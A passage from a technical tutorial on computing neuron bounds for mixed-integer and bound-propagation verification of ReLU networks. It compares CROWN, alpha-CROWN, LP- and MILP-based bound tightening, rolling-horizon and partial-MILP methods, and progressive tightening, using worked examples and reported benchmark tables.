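A mixed-integer program needs good bounds on every unstable neuron, not just on the network's output. Slopes tuned only for the output may leave some hidden neurons with loose bounds. The remedy is to treat each unstable neuron as an output in turn and tune separate slopes for each of its bounds, but the number of slopes then grows roughly with the square of the number of unstable neurons.

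### Why propagation cannot beat the linear program

We can also find a linear program's optimum by combining its constraints. If we multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up, the sum may give a bound on the objective. The multipliers are called dual variables, and any set of them that yields a bound is a feasible dual solution. The best such bound equals the optimum of the linear program.

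For r, the relevant inequalities and multipliers are:

- h1 ≤ (a1 + 2)/2, multiplied by 1
- h2 ≥ a2, multiplied by α
- h2 ≥ 0, multiplied by 1 − α

Adding them gives r ≤ (a1 + 2)/2 − α·a2, which is the inequality CROWN used. The slope α therefore divides the weight between the two lower sides of the triangle. In step 5, CROWN adds the inequalities that define the input box, again with suitable multipliers.

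Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved this connection for a general class of networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They also showed that CROWN corresponds to one choice of dual variables that is quick to compute. It follows that, with the same bounds on earlier neurons, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program, and the best choice gives the same bound. α-CROWN can therefore in principle match the linear program without calling a solver.

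### Tuning earlier bounds at the same time

Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program. This can happen because verifiers often compute the bounds of the hidden neurons by a quick method, fix them, and solve a linear program only for the output. If the fixed bounds are loose, the triangles in that program are loose too. α-CROWN can optimize the slopes used for the hidden bounds together with those used for the output bound, so the triangles shrink during the optimization.

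The output y of the example network shows the difference. Suppose we take CROWN's bounds for p, q and r from the table, without combining them with the interval bounds. Then p is off, and the upper lines for q and r add up to

y ≤ 0.6·h1 − 0.4·h2 + 1.7

| Method | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 |
| CROWN throughout | 3.1 |
| CROWN for p, q and r, then a linear program for y | 2.9 |
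| Propagation with all slopes tuned | 7/3 |
| Linear programs for every layer | 7/3 |
| True maximum | 2 |

Tuned propagation gives tighter bounds than the linear program built on CROWN's fixed bounds. But it only matches LP-based OBBT, the layer-by-layer method from the previous section, and can never beat it. OBBT finds the tightest bounds the triangles allow at each layer, and tighter bounds on a neuron always give a triangle that fits inside the looser one. So the claim that α-CROWN outperforms linear programming is true of the common shortcut of using CROWN's fixed bounds in the linear program, but not of LP-based OBBT.

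### The convex relaxation barrier

Interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN all use relaxations no tighter than the triangle, so none of them can give tighter bounds than the best linear program over the triangles. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that a family of dual methods has the same limit, even though these methods start from the exact ReLU instead of its triangle.

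To see whether the barrier matters in practice, they solved the linear programs for every neuron of several image classifiers. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The table covers digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The middle columns give the share of test images that each method could not prove safe, including images the network already misclassifies. The last column gives the share for which the integer programs found an input that the network misclassifies.

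| Training | Change per pixel | Propagation, preset slopes | Linear programs | Integer programs | Wrong answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 13.48% | 10.16% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% | 16.25% |
| Certified bound on the loss | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 14.45% |

Each integer program had a one-hour limit, and timeouts explain the remaining gaps between the last two columns. For the adversarially trained network, linear programs settled about 10 percentage points more of the images than simple propagation did, and integer programs settled 37 points more. Tuned slopes can at most match the linear programs, so tuning could have gained at most about 10 points over simple propagation.

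The barrier limits how many binary variables these methods can eliminate beforehand, but a mixed-integer program built on propagated bounds is still exact.

Propagation can overcome the barrier if it uses tighter linear bounds. For example, the inequalities h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 from the previous section are enough to prove that q is off without a solver. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities of this kind in a fast propagation method, which verified more inputs than the best possible method restricted to triangles.

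### What propagation costs

CROWN bounds all neurons in a layer together, with one row of coefficients per neuron, so most of its work is matrix multiplication. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the running time as proportional to m²n³. Each layer needs its own pass back to the input, and each step of a pass multiplies two n-by-n matrices. Interval arithmetic multiplies a matrix by a vector at each layer, which takes time proportional to mn². For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, CROWN does thousands of times as many multiplications.

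On small networks, CROWN was orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear programs for every neuron. On a single CPU core in 2018, it took about 3.6 seconds for a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and 50 to 72 seconds for one with six layers of 2,048. These times probably cover many runs, because the experiments searched for the largest input change that CROWN could certify.

*Certified but Private* (2026) constructs cryptographic proofs that a network's bounds are correct. It also reports more recent times for CROWN itself, which takes 0.22 seconds for three layers of 1,024 neurons, 0.44 seconds for four such layers, and about 0.1 milliseconds for two layers of 128.

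Graphics processors (GPUs) widen the gap because they multiply matrices quickly, while linear programming solvers make little use of them. On one GPU, Xu and colleagues verified networks about 30 times as fast as a basic branch-and-bound method that solved linear programs, and up to 3 times as fast as the best complete verifiers of the time. These ratios compare whole verification runs, so they also reflect differences in branching.

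By 2026 this approach had grown into α,β-CROWN, a verifier that does its own branching and can bound tens of thousands of pieces of the input domain at once, according to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. They consider integer programming suited mainly to relatively shallow ReLU networks. For verifying a large network on a GPU, propagation has replaced the linear programs and usually the integer program too.

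### Propagated bounds inside integer programs

An integer program is still the natural choice when a network is part of a larger optimization problem. Propagation can then supply the program's constants l and u.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* tests this on neural controllers. Its algorithm, OvertPoly, encodes both the controller and the system it steers as integer programs, and computes which states the system can reach. The original version took its pre-activation bounds from MaxSens, a method without a backward pass. Replacing MaxSens with CROWN had different effects on two controllers:

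| Controller | Hidden layers | Unstable neurons with MaxSens | With CROWN | Change in run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 3 of 100 neurons | 126 | 53 | −13% |
| Car (Unicycle) | 1 of 500 neurons | 5 | 5 | negligible |

A backward pass can't tighten the bounds for the car's controller, because that network has only one hidden layer. For the cart, CROWN eliminated 58% of the network's binary variables but reduced the computation time by only 13%. One likely reason is that the program also has binary variables for the cart's physics, which tighter neuron bounds don't remove. A more compact encoding of the physics cut the time from 520 to 354 seconds. As expected, the computed set of reachable states had the same volume with either set of bounds.

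*EnerGNN* (2026) encodes a learned energy function as an integer program to solve combinatorial problems exactly. It still uses plain interval bounds, although the paper notes that the program's strength depends on how tight they are. CROWN would be an easy replacement whenever the encoded network has more than one hidden layer.

Bound propagation can also use information from the integer program. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that a general integer programming solver could quickly finish some problems on which specialized verifiers ran out of time, sometimes without any branching. The solver's advantage came from the cuts it adds to its relaxation. Their method, GCP-CROWN, runs the solver on the CPU with branching turned off, collects its cuts, and adds them to the propagation on the GPU. It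 solved every problem in one standard benchmark in under five seconds on average, and twice as many problems in a harder one as the winner of the 2021 verification competition.

### When a solver is still worth using

On small networks, bound propagation can lose its speed advantage. Linear programs with a few dozen neurons take milliseconds, the computation is too small to use a GPU fully, and α-CROWN may need many gradient steps. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay found that on deep control problems, α-CROWN took longer to converge than the linear programs took to solve.

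A solver also handles side constraints more easily. If a surrogate model's inputs must satisfy several linear inequalities, we can add them directly to every linear program. Standard CROWN can use them in step 5 by solving a small linear program for each bound, but constraints on hidden neurons or outputs require an extension such as GCP-CROWN. During branching, fixing some neurons on and others off may leave no possible input, which a linear program can detect but basic propagation may not. Xu and colleagues therefore kept a linear programming solver in their verifier solely for this check.

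For most integer programs over networks with several layers, it makes sense to propagate bounds first and then use a solver on the neurons that remain unstable. The propagated bounds also help the solver, since *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* notes that OBBT is more efficient when it starts from better bounds. If α-CROWN has converged for every neuron, though, linear programs over the same triangles cannot tighten the bounds further. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* argues that further tightening then requires keeping the binary variables in the bounding problems.

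## What is gained by keeping the binary variables in the bounding problems?

The triangles allow h1 + h2 to reach 3 in the example network, so neither linear programs over the triangles nor α-CROWN, however long it runs, can prove that q is always off. MILP-based OBBT removes this error by minimizing and maximizing each pre-activation under the same constraints, but with every z required to be 0 or 1.

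### The exact range

With the binary variables kept, every solution of the bounding problem corresponds to a real input, so the optimum is the neuron's true minimum or maximum. This holds even if the bounds on earlier neurons are loose, as long as they are valid. Loose earlier bounds only make the solver slower, whereas in a linear program they make the later bounds loose.

However, keeping the binary variables makes each bounding problem an integer program, which Badilla and colleagues point out is NP-hard to solve. The program for a neuron in the tenth layer contains the binary variables of all the unstable neurons in the previous nine layers.

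In the example network there are only two binary variables to consider, so we can go through all the cases when maximizing h1 + h2:

| z of first neuron | z of second neuron | h1 + h2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a1 + a2 = 2·x1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | a1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | a2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 2, so p ≤ −1.5 and q ≤ −0.5, and both neurons are stably inactive. Of the network's five neurons, only r and the two in the first layer still need a binary variable. The main program therefore has three binary variables, instead of the four it would have if linear programs were used to compute the bounds.

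A solver finds the exact bound of 2 by branch and bound. The root relaxation gives a bound of 3. Setting the first neuron's z to 0 lowers this to 2, but setting it to 1 leaves it at 3, because the second neuron's triangle relaxation still allows h2 = 1 at the input (1, 1). The solver must also split on the second neuron before the bound falls to 2 in every branch. Keeping only one of the two binary variables would therefore not have improved the bound.

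Grimstad and Andersson measured the gain on networks that approximate quadratic functions of two variables, averaging over ten models:

| Binary variables in the bounding problems | Average distance between bounds | Neurons proved always off | Bounding time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relaxed | 2.75 | 12.3% | 0.37 |
| Some relaxed | 2.60 | 12.7% | 1.58 |
| All kept | 2.23 | 16.7% | 1.96 |

The partly relaxed version took 80% as long as the exact one but achieved less than a third of its improvement. Relaxing some of the binary variables is therefore not always a good compromise, and much depends on which ones are relaxed.

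### Stopping before the optimum

The solver does not have to solve these programs to optimality. While maximizing a pre-activation, it tracks the value of the best solution it has found and an upper limit (the dual bound) that comes from the relaxations of the nodes it has not yet finished. The true maximum lies between these two values. For h1 + h2, a solver that has processed only the root may have found the solution (1, 1), with value 2, and a dual bound of 3. If it stops there, the upper bound to use is 3, since a better solution might still exist.

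Badilla and colleagues use the solver's best dual bound when it does not find an optimal solution in time. The first dual bound is the optimum of the LP relaxation, and branching can only improve it. Given the same earlier bounds, an interrupted integer program therefore yields a bound at least as tight as the corresponding linear program does, provided the solver finished the root relaxation.

The solver can also stop as soon as its bounds determine the neuron's sign. This rule already helped with linear programs, but it saves more time here because branching can take far longer than solving the root relaxation. When we maximize p, the root relaxation gives −0.5, which proves that p is always off, so the solver stops without branching. The true maximum is −1.5, but finding it would not help, because p no longer needs big-M constants. When we maximize q, the root relaxation gives 0.5, which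 leaves the sign undetermined, so the solver has to continue.

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, by Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), combines this rule with a limit of 30 seconds per subproblem. On one hard verification problem with a five-layer network, bounding the third and fourth ReLU layers without early stopping took more than four hours, so Zhao and colleagues gave each subproblem 24 processor threads instead of two. Nearly as many neurons became stable with early stopping as without it, and many bounds improved only marginally after the first 30 seconds.

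### The rolling horizon

Early stopping limits the time per subproblem, but the subproblems still grow with depth. One remedy is the window of layers from the section on linear programs, which Huang, Fan and colleagues (2020) had already used with integer programs in *Divide and Slide*. To bound a neuron in layer l, they encode only the layers between l − s and l, for a chosen number s. They handle general activation functions by enclosing each one in a polygon, and they adjust the number of segments to control how tight the enclosure is.

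Zhao and colleagues call their version a rolling horizon. The horizon length H is the largest number of weight matrices that a subproblem may contain. As the method moves towards the output, the window moves with it. In a network with four hidden layers and an output layer, the windows begin at these points:

| Layer to be bounded | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | network inputs | network inputs | network inputs |
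| 3 | outputs of layer 1 | network inputs | network inputs |
| 4 | outputs of layer 2 | outputs of layer 1 | network inputs |

The first layer needs no subproblem, because its interval bounds are already exact on an input box.

With H = 2, the bounds on layer 2 are exact if the solver finishes. For layer 3, the subproblem lets the outputs of layer 1 vary independently within their bounds, even though they all depend on the same inputs. For layer 4, the same happens to the outputs of layer 2. With H = 3, only the subproblem for layer 4 loses the connection to the inputs, and with H = 4 none does.

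A short window can loosen the bound. Suppose a second layer passes h1 and h2 of the example network on unchanged, and a third layer adds them. With H = 2, the window begins at h1 and h2, which may both be 2, so the bound on the sum is 4. That is no better than interval arithmetic, even though the solver handled every ReLU in the window exactly. With H = 3, the window reaches x1 and x2, and the bound is 2.

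The loss is often smaller, because the subproblem includes all bounds proved so far as constraints. Take the network in which each layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs. Let s and d be the outputs of the first layer, each between 0 and 2. The difference neuron in the third layer then has the pre-activation

(s + d) − max(0, s − d)

which equals 2d if s ≥ d, and s + d otherwise. It is never negative, so a window with H = 2 proves the neuron stably active. The linear programs over all earlier layers left its lower bound at −1. The upper bound is exact as well, because the method has already proved s + d ≤ 2 for the second layer, and this limits the third-layer difference to 2. In this network, windows with H = 2 give exact bounds at every depth.

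Trained networks are more sensitive to the choice of H. On the hard problem mentioned above, Zhao and colleagues found that H = 2 stabilized no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, the two whose windows no longer reach the inputs. With H = 3, they stabilized almost as many neurons as with the full network.

### A test on 85 verification problems

The main experiment uses 85 of the 90 problems in a digit-classification benchmark from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Zhao and colleagues dropped the other five because the α-CROWN code returned errors. For each problem, they computed bounds in five ways, gave the bounds to the Gurobi solver, and allowed 20 minutes for bounding and solving together. A problem counts as decided if the solver proves the network robust or finds an adversarial example.

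| Bounding method | Unstable neurons | Average bound width | Problems decided | Bounding time (s) | Solve time (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 4 | 709 | 712 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 62 | 4 | 346 | 349 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 61 | 5 | 341 | 346 |
| MILP-based OBBT, full network | 102 | 12.9 | 79 | 121 | 81 | 202 |
| MILP-based OBBT, rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | 80 | 90 | 65 | 155 |

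The neuron counts are averages out of 756, which matches the average size of all hidden layers after the first. Keeping the binary variables stabilized more than 60% of the neurons that α-CROWN had left unstable. α-CROWN's bounds are not always as tight as those from LP-based OBBT, so linear programs, which the study did not test, might have achieved part of this gain. The gain over linear programs can also be small. On regularized digit classifiers, Badilla and colleagues found the bounds from LP-based and MILP-based OBBT remarkably similar.

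Problems that ran out of time dominate the average total times. If each of the 23 problems left undecided with CROWN bounds counts as 1,200 seconds, they account for about 325 of CROWN's average of 349 seconds. On that assumption, the 62 problems decided with CROWN bounds took about 34 seconds on average, compared with about 90 seconds for the 80 decided with the rolling horizon. Zhao and colleagues confirm that propagation decides more problems when the time limit is short. The integer programs help on the harder problems, including three that leading complete verifiers had previously failed to decide.

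### Why the shorter window did not lose

In theory, the full-network subproblems give bounds at least as tight as the rolling horizon's, but in the experiment the rolling horizon gave slightly tighter bounds and decided one more problem.

Because of the time limit, a shorter window can give a better bound than the full problem. After 30 seconds, the solver returns the best bound it has proved so far, and it usually gets further on a smaller program. The shorter window has a looser optimum, but the solver may come close to it in 30 seconds, when it would have barely started on the full problem. Tighter bounds in one layer then help tighten the bounds in the next.

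The windows were also fairly long. Zhao and colleagues set H to 2, 3 and 5 for networks with three, five and seven layers. Their rule for placing windows makes every subproblem in the three-layer networks reach the inputs. In the deeper networks, only the last hidden layer has a shortened window, which omits just one layer. The two variants therefore differ only at that layer, and their similar results provide little evidence about what happens when the window is much shorter than the network.

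A single problem could account for most of the 16-second difference in solve time, because one timeout can add as much as 14 seconds to an average over 85 problems. The difference in bounding time is more informative, and it is consistent with the last hidden layer having the largest subproblems.

The full network did best on one measurement, the optimum of each main program's LP relaxation, which proves the property at once if it is positive. Zhao and colleagues found an average optimum of −25,232 with interval bounds, −578 with α-CROWN, −24.8 with the rolling horizon and −0.6 with the full network. A few problems with very loose relaxations may account for the difference between the last two, since the average bound widths favor the rolling horizon.

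### The hardware behind the times

As with linear programs, all the subproblems for a layer can run in parallel. Each ReLU layer in the benchmark has 256 neurons, and Zhao and colleagues used 512 processor threads, two for each neuron. Each neuron has a limit of 30 seconds for the maximum and 30 for the minimum, so a layer takes at most a minute.

Propagation took about five seconds or less on one graphics processor. The rolling horizon's 90 seconds on 512 threads could amount to nearly 13 thread-hours per problem, though the actual computation was probably smaller because threads become idle when their neuron is finished. A desktop computer with 16 threads would need about 48 minutes for 13 thread-hours, so its user could not expect these results within the 20-minute limit.

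The comparison also put OBBT at a disadvantage because its subproblems started from interval bounds rather than the much tighter bounds that CROWN had computed in a few seconds.

### Keeping only the binary variables that matter

A subproblem can include every layer and still have few binary variables if most of its neurons use the triangle relaxation. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) call this partial MILP in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*. For each neuron they bound, they keep K binary variables and relax the rest, so the solver considers at most 2^K combinations of binary values, however large the network is.

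The hard part is choosing the K neurons. According to Liao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues chose only from the layer directly before the target neuron, and ranked the neurons there by bound width times the absolute weight of the connection. This ranking doesn't account for whether that width affects the solution of the relaxation. If the weight is negative and we are maximizing, the linear program already sets the neuron's output to its lowest value, which is the correct ReLU output, so keeping the binary variable gains nothing, however wide the bounds are.

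Liao and colleagues first solve the linear program and look at its solution. For a neuron directly before the target, the score is

weight × (output in the LP solution − true ReLU output for the same pre-activation)

For neurons further back, the score uses an estimate of how correcting the output would change the layers in between. A neuron's score is provably never smaller than the improvement from keeping only its binary variable, so a neuron with a score of zero cannot help on its own.

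Keeping the binary variable of a neuron with score 0 may still tighten the bound if we also keep others. When we maximize h1 + h2 in the example network, the linear program may return the input (1, 1) with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The first neuron's output is correct, so its score is 0, but the second should output 0, so its score is 1. If we keep only the second neuron's binary variable, the bound is still 3, because at (1, −1) the correct h2 is 2 and the first neuron's triangle relaxation allows h1 = 1. The bound falls to 2 only if we keep both binary variables.

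The score works well in larger networks. On an image classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, Liao and colleagues needed 4 binary variables per neuron to reach the average bound width that the older ranking reached with 24. Scores adapted from branching rules, which do not use the LP solution, needed about twice as many variables as the new score.

The test also included the full integer program for the output layer, with time limits between 100 and 2,000 seconds. Partial MILP gave better bounds in less than a tenth of the time. As with the rolling horizon, the solver got a better bound by finishing an easier problem than by stopping partway through the exact one.

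The number of binary variables to keep depends on depth, because each one adds more computation in a larger program. For fully connected networks, Liao and colleagues keep 48 when bounding the second layer, at least 21 for the third, 11 for the fourth and 6 for the fifth, and at least 14 for the output. Since the other neurons remain relaxed, loose bounds in one layer carry over to the next. Using partial MILP instead of linear programs for the second layer of a digit classifier made the third layer's bounds much tighter.

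Their verifier first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and uses partial MILP only on the images still undecided. The table gives the share of 100 images left undecided and the average time per image. Refined β-CROWN computes bounds for the first layers with full integer programs before branching.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000-second limit | Refined β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN, then partial MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
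| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | – | 10% (402 s) |
| Color images, 16,634 ReLUs | 20% (373 s) | – | 11% (417 s) |

On the smallest network, a single integer program for the whole verification problem verified 40% of the images with a limit of 10,000 seconds, while the many small programs verified 77%. Partial MILP ran on 20 processor threads, so MILP-based bounding does not require a cluster. But Liao and colleagues chose these networks because they are hard for branch and bound. On an easy network with 107,496 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN settled every image in two seconds without the integer programs.

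Another way to save time is to tighten fewer neurons. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriStable, a verifier that does this during its search. At selected points, it takes the 64 undecided neurons whose lower or upper bound is closest to zero and tightens them in parallel with integer programs. For each neuron, it starts with the bound nearer to zero and skips the other if the neuron becomes stable. The search has already fixed some neurons by then, so the programs have fewer binary variables, and a neuron may be stable in one branch even if it is unstable in others.

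Duong and colleagues tested this method on 51 hard problems with a 15-minute limit. VeriStable solved 4 with neither tightening nor parallel search, 6 with tightening alone, 14 with parallel search alone, and 38 with both. Tightening neurons early removes whole branches, so the parallel search covers more of what is left. Both this method and partial MILP select neurons by a fixed formula rather than a trained model.

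### Networks that process graphs

Binary variables in a bounding problem can represent the edges of a graph as well as the states of ReLUs. A message-passing neural network takes a graph as input, and each node updates its values by combining those of its neighbors. An attacker may add or remove edges, up to a fixed budget. In *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) represent each possible edge by a binary variable that multiplies the neighbor's contribution.

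CROWN is hard to apply here because its backward pass needs fixed weights between layers, and the attacker decides which connections exist. OBBT still works, since a solver can handle the edge variables like any others.

Hojny and colleagues found a faster way to use the budget. To get a lower bound for a node, they add up the lowest contributions of its original neighbors, then make the edge changes that reduce the sum most, up to the number the budget permits. This solves a one-layer window exactly, with the edge variables kept binary, by sorting the possible changes. In their small example, ignoring the budget gives bounds of −9 and 9 for one node, and using it raises the lower bound to −4.

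The bounds are also recomputed during branch and bound, after some edges have been fixed and part of the budget has been used. In the illustration, fixing four edges narrows the range to between −1 and 4.

On 5,915 problems from one benchmark, the budget-based bounds reduced the SCIP solver's average time from 606 to 231 seconds and increased the number it solved within two hours from 5,579 to 5,831. Updating the bounds during the search did not help on average on this benchmark, where SCIP took 246 seconds and solved 5,817 problems. On the 44 robust problems of a second benchmark, updating the bounds reduced the average time from 336 to 238 seconds.

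Most problems in the second benchmark are not robust, so the solver only needs to find one successful attack. With Gurobi, the tighter bounds increased the average time on that benchmark from 35 to 60 seconds. Hojny and colleagues also tried LP-based OBBT on robust problems. Its bounds were tighter than the budget-based ones, but the solve times were about the same.

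## How does progressive tightening decide where to spend effort?

Interval arithmetic takes almost no time per neuron, while an integer program can take minutes. Many neurons don't need the slower method, because their bounds stop mattering once the sign of the pre-activation is known. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use what they call progressive bounds tightening, which tries the fastest method first on each neuron and a slower one only if the sign is still unknown.

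### The procedure

The list of methods runs from the cheapest to the most expensive. For each neuron, the procedure is:

```
l = −∞,  u = +∞
for each method in the list:
    u = min(u, upper bound from this method)
    if u ≤ 0:  return (l, u)      always off, so h = 0
    l = max(l, lower bound from this method)
    if l ≥ 0:  return (l, u)      always on, so h = a
return (l, u)                     still unstable
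```

The procedure may end with l = −∞ for a neuron that is always off, which is harmless because h = 0 whatever l is. A neuron that is always on needs a finite u because interval arithmetic in the next layer uses it. Computing u first guarantees a finite value.

But computing the upper bound u first wastes time on neurons that are always on. In the residual network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, about 96,000 of the 107,496 neurons were always on and about 9,500 were always off. Once interval arithmetic has supplied both bounds, it is better to start the solver with the one nearer to zero, as the verifier VeriStable does.

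The same idea works for a unit that outputs the largest of its inputs, except that the threshold is the largest known lower bound instead of zero. If three inputs lie in [1, 3], [−2, 0.5] and [0, 4], the threshold is 1, so the second input can never be the largest and its bounds need no more work. Because the inputs share this threshold, Tjeng and colleagues run each method on all of them before moving to the next method.

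### A run on the example network

The first layer needs only interval arithmetic, which is exact when the input domain is a box. For the second layer, suppose the list of bounding methods contains interval arithmetic, linear programs and integer programs.

| Neuron | Interval arithmetic | Linear programs | Integer programs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | [−3.5, 0.5] | u = −0.5, stop | not needed | always off |
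| q | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] | u = −0.5, stop | always off |
| r | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | unstable |

This takes five linear programs and three integer programs. Going straight to integer programs, with the same stopping rule, would take four integer programs, one each for p and q and two for r. The progressive order therefore avoids one integer program but adds five linear programs, which isn't worthwhile on a network this small. It helps in networks where the faster methods settle most of the neurons.

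Neurons that really switch, such as r, take the most computation because they go through every stage. Filtering with sample inputs would have avoided the four solver calls for r, none of which changed anything here.

### Does stopping early cost anything?

Tjeng and colleagues write that their approach saves time "without affecting the strength of the problem formulation". This holds for the neuron's own encoding because h = 0 and h = a contain neither l nor u. It also holds for later linear programs because they already imply any bound that a skipped linear program would have given.

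By contrast, interval arithmetic in the next layer uses only the stored bounds. In the stacked network, each layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs. The sum in layer 2 adds two non-negative outputs, so interval arithmetic bounds it by 0 and 4. Since l = 0, the procedure stops with an upper bound of 4, although the true maximum is 2. The table shows how this stored upper bound affects the bound on the sum in layer 3, whose true maximum is 4.

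| Upper bound stored for the sum in layer 2 | Interval bound on the sum in layer 3 | Linear program's bound on the same sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (stopped after interval arithmetic) | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 (from a linear program) | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 (exact) | 4 | 4 |

Suppose another neuron in layer 3 subtracts 5.5 from this sum. With the unfinished bound of 4, interval arithmetic gives the neuron an upper bound of 0.5, so it looks unstable. With the bound of 3, its upper bound is −0.5, so it is always off. If a linear program is solved next, it will show that the neuron is always off anyway, and stopping early adds one extra solve. If interval arithmetic is the last method used for that layer, the neuron keeps an unnecessary binary variable.

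The last row shows a second exception. The relaxation does not imply a bound that comes from an integer program, so adding the exact bound of 2 as a constraint tightens even the linear program. Liao and colleagues add the bounds of all earlier neurons to each bounding problem, so a tighter bound on a stable neuron can help in their method.

The claim does hold for the procedure Tjeng and colleagues tested, which had only two stages, interval arithmetic and then linear programs. Every neuron that interval arithmetic cannot show to be always on or always off gets the same linear programs as it would without early stopping. If integer programs are the last stage, early stopping can leave the relaxation slightly looser. When a later layer relies on intervals, it may be worth solving one more linear program for the upper bound of each neuron that is always on.

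### What each part of the method contributes

Tjeng and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time to measure what each part contributes. They did this partly because none of the four earlier integer-programming verifiers had public code to compare with. They tested a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with a certified bound on the loss, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The times are averages per image.

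| Removed | Bounding (s) | Solving (s) | Total (s) | Mean nodes | Median nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Progressive order | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Restricted input domain | 1.49 (after a one-off 3,593) | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 65 | 0.47% |
| Separate l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 105 | 3.00% |

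In the second row, linear programs are used for every neuron from the start. Bounding takes more than twice as long, but the solver explores the same number of nodes on average, as we would expect if early stopping doesn't weaken the mixed-integer program.

The progressive order halved the total time only because bounding made up 98% of it. An adversarially trained network of the same shape took 136 seconds per image, so a similar saving of about four seconds would make little difference. The choice of solver mattered more than the order of the methods. The average time rose from 3.5 seconds with Gurobi to 19 seconds with Cbc and 36 with GLPK, both open-source solvers.

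The last row replaces l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. This slows the main search because it enlarges the triangles. It also made bounding about 1,300 times slower, because the bounding problems for later layers contain the encodings of earlier neurons.

Suppose a neuron has the same interval bounds as p, −3.5 and 0.5. Its output is at most 0.5, but the encoding with M = 3.5 allows outputs up to 3.5. If interval arithmetic for the next layer uses 3.5 as the upper bound, it identifies fewer neurons as always active or always inactive, and more of them go to the solver.

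The larger number of linear programs can explain only part of the slowdown. In the second row, sending every neuron to the linear programs takes only 7.66 seconds, so each program must also have become far slower, probably because stable neurons were treated as unstable. An interval from −M to M always contains zero, so if the bounds are made symmetric before the sign test, no neuron counts as stable. Each linear program then includes triangle relaxations for thousands of neurons, whereas the original method left about 121 unstable neurons in the whole network. If this is right, testing the signs first and making only the remaining bounds symmetric would make the slowdown much smaller.

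### Restricted and full input domains

The third row of the ablation concerns computing bounds once for all possible images and reusing them. This works because bounds that are valid for every possible image are also valid for the small box around any one image. Tjeng and colleagues computed these bounds in about an hour and added the limits of the small box only when solving the main program.

The bounds were then far too wide. A black pixel that can change by up to 0.1 has the range [0, 0.1], since pixel values can't be negative, while the full range is [0, 1], ten times as wide. Neurons that never switch between active and inactive near one image may well do so somewhere among all images.

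The example network shows the loss even when the reused bounds are exact. On the small box 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4, all five neurons are stable and the maximum of y is 0.8. With exact bounds from the full box, a1, a2 and r all range from −2 to 2, so three neurons keep their binary variables. At the input (0.5, 0.4), the relaxation then allows:

- h1 = (0.9 + 2)/2 = 1.45, although the true output is 0.9
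- h2 = 0.1, which is correct
- r = 1.45 − 0.1 = 1.35
- y = (1.35 + 2)/2 = 1.675, more than twice the true maximum

Reusing bounds saved no time, even over many images. Tjeng and colleagues report that verifying the full test set took about 10 hours with fresh bounds for each image. At 57.96 seconds per image, verifying the 10,000 images with reused bounds would take about 162 hours, including one hour for the one-off bound computation.

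The shortcut has no drawback when the optimizer may choose any input, as in many surrogate models, because the full domain is then the relevant one.

### Adding or dropping a stage

Tjeng and colleagues suggested using other methods between interval arithmetic and linear programs, and CROWN is an obvious candidate. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay add that starting with bound propagation also makes the later bounding problems faster to solve, because their relaxations are tighter.

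In the example network, CROWN combined with interval arithmetic gives the same bounds as the linear programs, so we could skip the linear programs and go straight to the integer programs.

Suppose a stage takes time c per neuron and settles a share s of the neurons it receives, and the next stage takes time C per neuron. The average time per neuron is c + (1 − s)C with the first stage and C without it. As a rough rule, the first stage is therefore worth including if s is greater than c/C.

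Sosnin and Tsay timed each method separately on whole controllers, which gives an idea of this threshold for linear programs placed before integer programs:

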